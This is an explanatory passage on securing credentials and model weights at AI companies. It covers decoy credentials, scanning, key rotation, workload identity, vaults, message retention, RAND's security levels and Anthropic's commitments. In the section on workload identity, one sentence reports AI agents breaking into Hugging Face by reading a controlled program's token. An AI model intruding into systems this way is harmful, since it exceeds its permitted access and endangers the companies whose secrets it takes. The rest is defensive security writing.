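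Decoys also work after an intruder has copied the text and left. A decoy in the support cases stolen in the Drift campaign would have raised an alarm if the intruder had tried it, even though the victims had no logs of the search. The React2Keys attackers tested which of their stolen keys worked, so a decoy among them could have exposed the theft. If a company puts a different decoy in each place, the alarm also shows which text the intruder has.

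The placement of decoys strongly affects whether an intruder sees them. The intruder at Cloudflare opened about 0.1% of the wiki's pages, choosing ones on subjects such as remote access and password resets. A few decoys on those subjects would have had much better odds of being seen, whereas a hundred on random pages would have given only about a 10% chance that the intruder would see even one.

However, a decoy triggers an alarm only when someone uses it. Cloudflare did not report that the intruder used any credential from the wiki, so a decoy there might never have triggered an alarm. A careful intruder may also suspect a key that is too easy to find. GitGuardian sells decoys called honeytokens, but its 2026 report gives no figures for how often they catch anyone. Decoys are worth using because they are cheap and their alarms are unusually clear, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence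 that no intruder is present.

Decoy credentials still cause false alarms. The company's own scanner may find one and test it, a new engineer may copy one into a script, or an AI agent working for an employee may try one. Somebody therefore has to keep a list of the decoys outside the wiki.

### What scanning and monitoring cost

A scanner that covers private messages has to read what employees write to each other about their health, their pay and their managers. Search records can be just as personal, since they may show who has been looking up redundancy terms. A company can limit the loss of privacy by showing staff only the suspected secret and a few words around it. It can also restrict the use of search records to investigations of a particular account, but then it can't notice an intruder from the searches alone.

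According to Salesforce's *Use Discovery and Audit Logs APIs*, apps that monitor messages across a whole Slack organisation need a special interface. It is available only on the Enterprise+ plan, and the organisation's owner has to ask Slack to enable it. These restrictions protect employees but leave smaller companies with fewer ways to scan private channels for exposed secrets.

Staff time spent on alerts often costs more than the software. People who have dismissed fifty false alarms in a row are likely to dismiss the next alert without reading it properly. A company that turns on every detector at once may therefore catch less than one that starts with keys that have a distinctive format, deals with those it finds, and adds looser patterns as it has time to check the results.

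Intruders can also use the scanner. MITRE lists TruffleHog among the tools that have obtained credentials from messaging applications, including Slack. An intruder who obtained the company's list of the scanner's findings would not need to search.

The company can reduce this risk by having the scanner store a fingerprint of each secret instead of the secret itself. A fingerprint is a string calculated from the secret that can't be turned back into it, but is enough to recognise further copies. An intruder can still discover a short password by calculating the ordinary fingerprints of millions of likely passwords and looking for a match. The scanner should therefore add a key of its own to the calculation, and the company should keep that key in a different system from the findings.

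The list of locations is still sensitive, because it shows where to find secrets that work until somebody rotates them. Alerts need the same care, because many scanners can report findings by opening a ticket or posting in a chat channel. If the report includes the password, the company has another copy of it in a place where people search.

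## Making a found credential worth less

Deleting the payroll password from chat doesn't stop the password from working. An intruder who has already copied the message, or who later finds another copy, can still use it. To see how long exposed credentials keep working, GitGuardian took credentials that people had published in code on GitHub and that had worked in 2022, and retested them in January 2025 and January 2026. Nearly 70% still worked at the first retest and over 64% at the second. Fewer than one in ten of those that passed the first retest had stopped working a year later. At that rate, it would take more than seven years for half of the rest to stop working.

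The 64% figure is for credentials leaked in public, so the rate for passwords posted in chat may differ. Some of the public credentials probably belong to abandoned hobby projects that nobody has a reason to clean up, and a company with a security team may do better. But GitGuardian emails people when it detects that they have published a secret, while someone who posts a password in a chat channel gets no warning unless the company scans its chat.

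Even people who are warned about an exposed key often remove it from view without revoking it. When Demir and colleagues told website owners about working keys on their pages, the owners removed about half of the exposed keys within two weeks but revoked only about 26%. After nearly six months they had revoked about 44%, but the number of keys visible on the sites had risen again, from 706 to 1,019. Developers had probably republished some by accident, which is easy to do while the old key still works and programs still need it.

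The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, advises users to revoke an exposed credential first, then save the log or transcript that shows where it went, and only then delete it from files and logs. A company that starts by deleting a message containing the credential leaves the credential working and may lose its best evidence of who could have read it.

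### Why companies put off rotation

*What Challenges Do Developers Face About Checked-in Secrets in Software Artifacts?* (2023) quotes one developer's advice to another: "Consider your credentials compromised. Change them." The advice is right but can be hard to follow.

Suppose Tomás finds the payroll password in chat and wants to change it. The engineer who created the account left years ago, so he has to work out who is responsible for it now. Then he has to find everything that uses the password, such as the nightly backup, a reporting script, and a spreadsheet that fetches figures for the finance team once a month. GitGuardian notes that copies also end up in build systems, in packaged programs and with suppliers. If Tomás misses the spreadsheet, it fails three weeks later, and nobody connects the failure with the new password.

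An administrator's fear of breaking something by replacing a password is reasonable. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* (2022) cites a 14-hour outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2021, caused by an error in rotating an authentication secret. An administrator who makes such an error is blamed immediately, while the risk of leaving an old password in place may never cause harm. Of the problems GitGuardian flagged with credentials used by its customers' programs, 60.4% were secrets overdue for replacement.

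Tomás can follow a safer procedure when a service accepts two keys at once. He issues a new key, moves the programs to it one at a time, and watches the logs until nothing uses the old one. He then disables the old key, waits a while in case something breaks, and deletes it. This can take weeks, and an intruder who has the old key can use it until he disables it. If he has good reason to think an intruder has the key, it is usually better to disable it immediately and accept the outage.

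Rotation also depends on somebody reporting the leak. For *Pushed by Accident*, Krause, Klemmer and colleagues (2023) interviewed 14 developers who had experienced a leak of secrets in code. Ten had revoked or replaced the secret, but three had done neither. In the accompanying survey of 109 developers, one respondent described a team leader who removed everyone from a project because he thought one member was involved in a leak. Krause and colleagues warn that such reactions may discourage people from reporting later leaks.

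The issuer of a credential can sometimes cancel it when the owner doesn't. GitGuardian and Google found leaked private keys that matched certificates, which prove a website's identity to visitors' browsers. GitGuardian emailed about 600 organisations, and fewer than one in ten replied. The researchers then contacted the issuing authorities, which revoked all the certificates. A payroll password has no outside issuer, so only the company can cancel it.

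### How much an expiry date helps

A credential that expires stops working even if nobody notices the leak. How much this helps depends on how long the credential lasts and how old the message is when an intruder reads it.

Suppose somebody posts a key in chat at a random moment in the key's life, and an intruder finds it 30 days later. Assume that nobody cancels the key early, that it stops working exactly on time, and that nobody posts its replacement. If the key lasts L days in total, the time it has left when somebody posts it is equally likely to be anything from zero to L. The chance that it still works d days later is therefore:

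1 − d/L, or zero if d is greater than L

A 90-day key found after 30 days has a 1 − 30/90, or about 67%, chance of still working. A one-hour key has certainly expired by then, and a permanent key certainly still works.

An intruder can also read older messages. Suppose the company has kept five years of chat (1,825 days), and people posted keys at a steady rate throughout. If keys last 90 days, the chance that one still works falls evenly from 100% if it was posted today to zero if it was posted 90 days ago, an average of 50%. Across the whole archive, about 2.5% of the keys still work (0.5 × 90/1,825).

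| How long keys last | Chance that a key works 30 days after the leak | Share of keys in five years of chat that still work |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0% | About 0.001% |
| 90 days | 67% | 2.5% |
| For ever | 100% | 100% |

Changing keys every 90 days makes nearly all the keys in a message archive useless, but one posted last month will probably still work. An intruder who knows this will start with the newest messages.

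The assumptions overstate the benefit of rotation. People often share a key when it is new, for example to help a colleague set something up. A 90-day key that somebody posts on its first day will still work 30 days later. If a team posts each new password in the same channel, the intruder only has to read the latest message. And if people change a password by putting the new year on the end, the intruder can guess the current one from an expired one. Scheduled rotation therefore works best for random keys that software replaces without anyone seeing them.

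### Programs that prove what they are

Workload identity removes the need to give a program a stored key. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) describes SPIFFE, an open standard for this. While running, a program receives a signed document that names it, and other services check the signature with a public key. Joana therefore has no key to write into her job script.

It is hard to identify a program that has no password to show. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) explains how SPIRE, the standard's reference software, does it. A central server issues the identity documents, and each machine runs a helper program called an agent. The agent first proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document from the cloud provider or with a security chip. When Joana's training job requests an identity, the agent checks with the operating system or Kubernetes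 which program made the request and how it was scheduled. If the details match a program the company has registered, the job gets its document. It can then use the document to get temporary access to the training data, and renew it before it expires.

The job script and old logs contain no credentials that still work, but an intruder who controls the running job can use its identity, because the SPIFFE agent checks only which program is asking. At Hugging Face, the AI agents that broke in read the token of a program they controlled, and a shorter token lifetime would not have stopped them from fetching the next one. SPIFFE also only identifies programs. Another system has to decide what each program may read, and if an administrator gives a program access to every folder, an intruder who controls it gets the same access. The SPIFFE agent may also rely on a secret that somebody put on the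 machine during setup to prove its own identity, and that secret then needs protection.

Someone has to run the server, and each service has to accept the new documents, but old databases often accept only a password. If Joana runs her notebook on her laptop, no cluster can verify its identity. She would have to log in for a temporary key each morning or run the notebook on the cluster. A three-week training run with one-hour credentials has to renew them hundreds of times, and a failed renewal can stop the run.

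Few developers seem to think of short-lived secrets. When Krause and colleagues surveyed 109 people in 2021, only six mentioned short-lived secrets or regular rotation as a way to prevent leaks, while 60 mentioned keeping secrets outside the code. Cloud services have since made temporary credentials easier to use, so more people might mention them today.

### Limiting where a key works and what it opens

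A company that can't replace a permanent key can still limit where the key works. An administrator gives the service a list of network addresses, and the service refuses the key from any other address. For keys that customers' web pages use, *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* recommends a similar list of permitted web addresses.

Accepting a key only from a list of network addresses works well against somebody who copies the chat and tries the keys from outside the company's network. It works less well against an intruder who is still inside. If the list covers the whole network, a request through an employee's VPN connection looks legitimate. The list should name only the server that needs the key, so that the intruder has to break into that server as well.

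A stricter method keeps the key inside a security chip, which signs requests but never reveals the key. Nobody can paste such a key into a ticket, though an intruder who controls the computer may be able to make the chip sign something. Both methods hinder researchers, who work from home and run jobs on whichever machines are free. Rented machines often have a different address each time, so an address list that is correct one day may block a job the next.

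Narrow permissions limit the damage an intruder can do with a credential, wherever it is used. Of the 119 working GitHub tokens that Demir and colleagues found on public websites, some gave access to no repositories, while one gave access to 3,496. Holders may not know how much access their tokens give. One developer of firmware for radio transmitters told the researchers that his leaked token could only read public projects. When he checked, he found that it had full access, including the right to change the firmware that manufacturers put in drones and toys.

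To limit what a key can do, an administrator lists the actions and folders that the program using it needs, allows only those, and tests the program. Joana's training job needs to read one folder of training data and write to one folder of checkpoints, but it doesn't need to delete backups or rent new machines. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* cites a case in which an attacker used a leaked Amazon storage key to start 140 machines overnight, which cost the owner $6,000. The attacker could not have started those machines with a key limited to storage.

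Even with narrow permissions, an intruder who finds a job's key can do whatever the job can do, and a key that reads only the checkpoint folder still gives access to the model. Narrow permissions also delay researchers. For example, a job that needs a new folder might fail overnight with a permission error when no administrator is available to fix it. If such delays are common, researchers will ask for access to everything or borrow a colleague's key. A company that wants narrow permissions has to answer requests quickly, or let researchers grant themselves temporary access to less sensitive data.

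### Vaults and the risk of keeping every key in one place

A vault stores secrets centrally and gives them to authorized people and programs. The wiki page for new engineers can then name the entry in the vault instead of giving the password. When the password changes, Tomás updates it once, and each program fetches the new version the next time it runs. GitGuardian recommends putting secrets into a vault before automating rotation, which makes sense because software can't rotate copies that nobody knows about.

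Marta's account can still fetch any secret the vault lets her see. People can also copy a password out of the vault and paste it into chat, as the colleague did during the payroll failure. The vault makes that password easier to replace the next morning, but somebody has to remember to do it. Almost all the developers Krause and colleagues interviewed complained about the time and cost of adopting a tool for managing secrets. One said his team would not use a vault because it would impose too many constraints.

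A more serious objection is that a vault concentrates risk, because an intruder who gets into it can take everything at once instead of searching thousands of messages. At Uber, the intruder reportedly did so with one administrator's password for the PAM system. In the LastPass breach, which RAND cites, intruders took over an employee's home computer and obtained the company's own vault. Demir and colleagues found a major international bank's cloud credentials in a public web file. Those credentials gave full rights over several Amazon services, including the one that stores secrets. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw at Smithery, which hosts connections between AI models and other tools. The flaw exposed a single token that gave control of more than 3,000 hosted servers and access to the keys of thousands of customers.

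The usual safeguard is to make sure no single credential opens the whole password vault. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* describes an arrangement in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a colleague, gives a business reason, and gets it for a limited time. For example, if Tomás needs the payroll administrator's password, he logs in with a hardware security key and asks for one hour's access. A colleague who has also used a hardware key approves the request. After an hour, his access ends and the vault changes the password.

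Under this arrangement, an intruder who found an administrator's password in an old script would also need a physical key and a second person, and the administrator's account would have no rights most of the time. Anthropic argues that even small AI companies can set this up.

Requiring a colleague's approval before the vault releases a secret is a good defence, but it doesn't cover everything. A backup program that runs overnight can't wait for approval, so it needs standing access to its own secrets, and the vault has to limit it to those. An approver who gets twenty requests a day may stop reading them, as people do with login prompts on their phones. An intruder using an employee's real chat account can make a request sound convincing. A flaw in the vault's software could also let an intruder bypass the approvals.

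So the objection is decisive against a vault that one password opens, which may be worse than scattered notes because the intruder doesn't have to search. But if each program can fetch only its own secrets and people need approval for the ones that grant the most access, a stolen account exposes less than it would in a company that keeps passwords on its wiki.

### Keeping less text and showing it to fewer people

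The remaining remedies make the credential harder to find without changing it. A company can set its chat to delete messages after, say, 90 days. If people posted passwords at a steady rate over five years, this removes about 95% of them from the channels. The administrator chooses a period for each channel, exempts anything the law requires the company to keep, and applies the same rule to exports and backups.

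Deleting chat messages after a short time doesn't stop an intruder who stays for a few weeks from reading new ones as they arrive, and it can't erase text that was already stolen. An intruder can also still use a deleted password if it appears anywhere else. Researchers may object more than most employees, because old messages can be the only record of why an experiment failed. They may respond by copying useful threads, passwords included, into the wiki, where the text lasts longer and more people can read it. Rotating keys every 90 days would have disabled more of them without deleting any messages, so short retention is better as an addition to rotation than as a substitute.

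Reducing the number of readers has a similar effect. If the payroll password is in a private channel with 12 members, a randomly chosen account at a company of 900 has a 1.3% chance of being able to read it, compared with 100% in an open channel. But intruders don't choose accounts at random. Lapsus$ looked up which accounts had high privileges, and the channel's 12 members would be obvious targets.

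To limit who can read each channel and folder, a company gives each one an owner, who reviews the list of readers and removes people who have moved to other work. It also replaces broad groups such as "All Staff" on old shares. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this kind of division the central principle for protecting AI research, with stricter limits at each higher level of security. They expect the first two levels to add little burden, but the top two to conflict with productivity more sharply than protecting model weights does, because research knowledge is harder to keep in one place. A researcher who can't see another team's channel may spend a month repeating an experiment that failed there. A company can protect passwords without most of this loss by moving them elsewhere and leaving the research discussion open.

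### RAND's levels for protecting model weights

RAND's 2024 report combines several of these remedies in its security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop most professional attackers who put in moderate effort, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND presents the levels as benchmarks, not as a certification standard. The table lists the measures that matter most once an intruder has found a credential.

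| Level | Measure | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each user gets the lowest rights the job needs, and nobody may share passwords | The credential opens less, and fewer passwords should end up in chat |
| 1 | A second factor for sensitive accounts | An employee's password is not enough |
| 2 | Keys that decrypt the weights stay in a key management system | Those keys don't lie in files as plain text |
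| 2 | A hardware security key for sensitive actions, again after about a minute | A copied password fails, and a stolen session soon does |
| 2 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops | A researcher's laptop has no copy to take |
| 3 | Software limits how users interact with the weights | A valid login can use the model but can't quickly copy it |
| 3 | Nobody has permanent access, and several people must approve each full copy | An old credential has probably lost its rights |
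| 3 | Decoys | An intruder may set off an alarm |

Limits on how people use the weights are the most valuable of these measures, because they still help when every login control has failed. One of several designs RAND suggests lets researchers run any code next to the weights but restricts how much data can leave, for example to one gigabyte per researcher each month. Copying an 800-gigabyte model takes under two hours over a fast connection, but with this limit it would take about 67 years through one stolen account.

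RAND recommends a wide safety margin. A thief might need only a quarter of each stored number to get a usable model, which cuts the time to about 17 years with one account, or four months with fifty stolen accounts. RAND also suggests limiting total output each year to less than 1% of the weights' size. For this model, that is eight gigabytes for all users combined, which is less than the monthly allowance would give one researcher in a year. The allowance therefore suits only much larger models or very few researchers.

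Level 3 would change researchers' daily work considerably. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should have the limited-output access, 50 should work with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 should be able to copy them. It acknowledges that many existing tools, including popular software for debugging and for studying models' internals, would not comply because they need full access to the weights. Sensitive actions would also have to wait for a security review.

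Decoys are the most disputed measure. RAND gives the example of a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, but reports that many experts consider such traps ineffective.

At level 2, a company either prevents stray copies of the weights or regularly searches its network for them. RAND's lists for the first three levels include no similar search for stray passwords in chat, wikis and tickets. A ban on sharing passwords is useful, but somebody will break it during an urgent repair, and the company needs a way to find out.

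### What AI developers have promised

RAND noted in 2024 that several AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had published voluntary safety frameworks, but that these did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it was protecting the weights of its most capable models with two-person authorisation, control over the software on employees' computers, and limits on how much data can leave its systems. The data limits resemble RAND's output limits. The measures are part of Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which aims to stop non-state attackers from stealing the weights.

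Anthropic has weakened the wording of its promises for future models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, though the specific measures may change. For more dangerous models, it recommends that the whole industry reach security roughly in line with RAND's level 4, but does not commit to doing so regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that a careful developer that stops on its own may leave the lead to less careful ones.

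In the May version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic aimed to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, with AI systems checking them for threats. It aimed to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements to its internal systems by July 2027. The policy describes such targets as public goals rather than hard commitments, and the company has since revised the roadmap. Anthropic also doubted that isolated networks, one of the designs RAND offers at level 3, would be feasible within one to two years.

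Anthropic withholds some details from the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers. That is a fair reason, but outsiders can't tell whether the list of improvements covers passwords in employees' chat as a result. The company could publish some figures without helping an intruder much, such as the share of its programs that still use permanent keys and how long it usually takes to revoke a leaked one.
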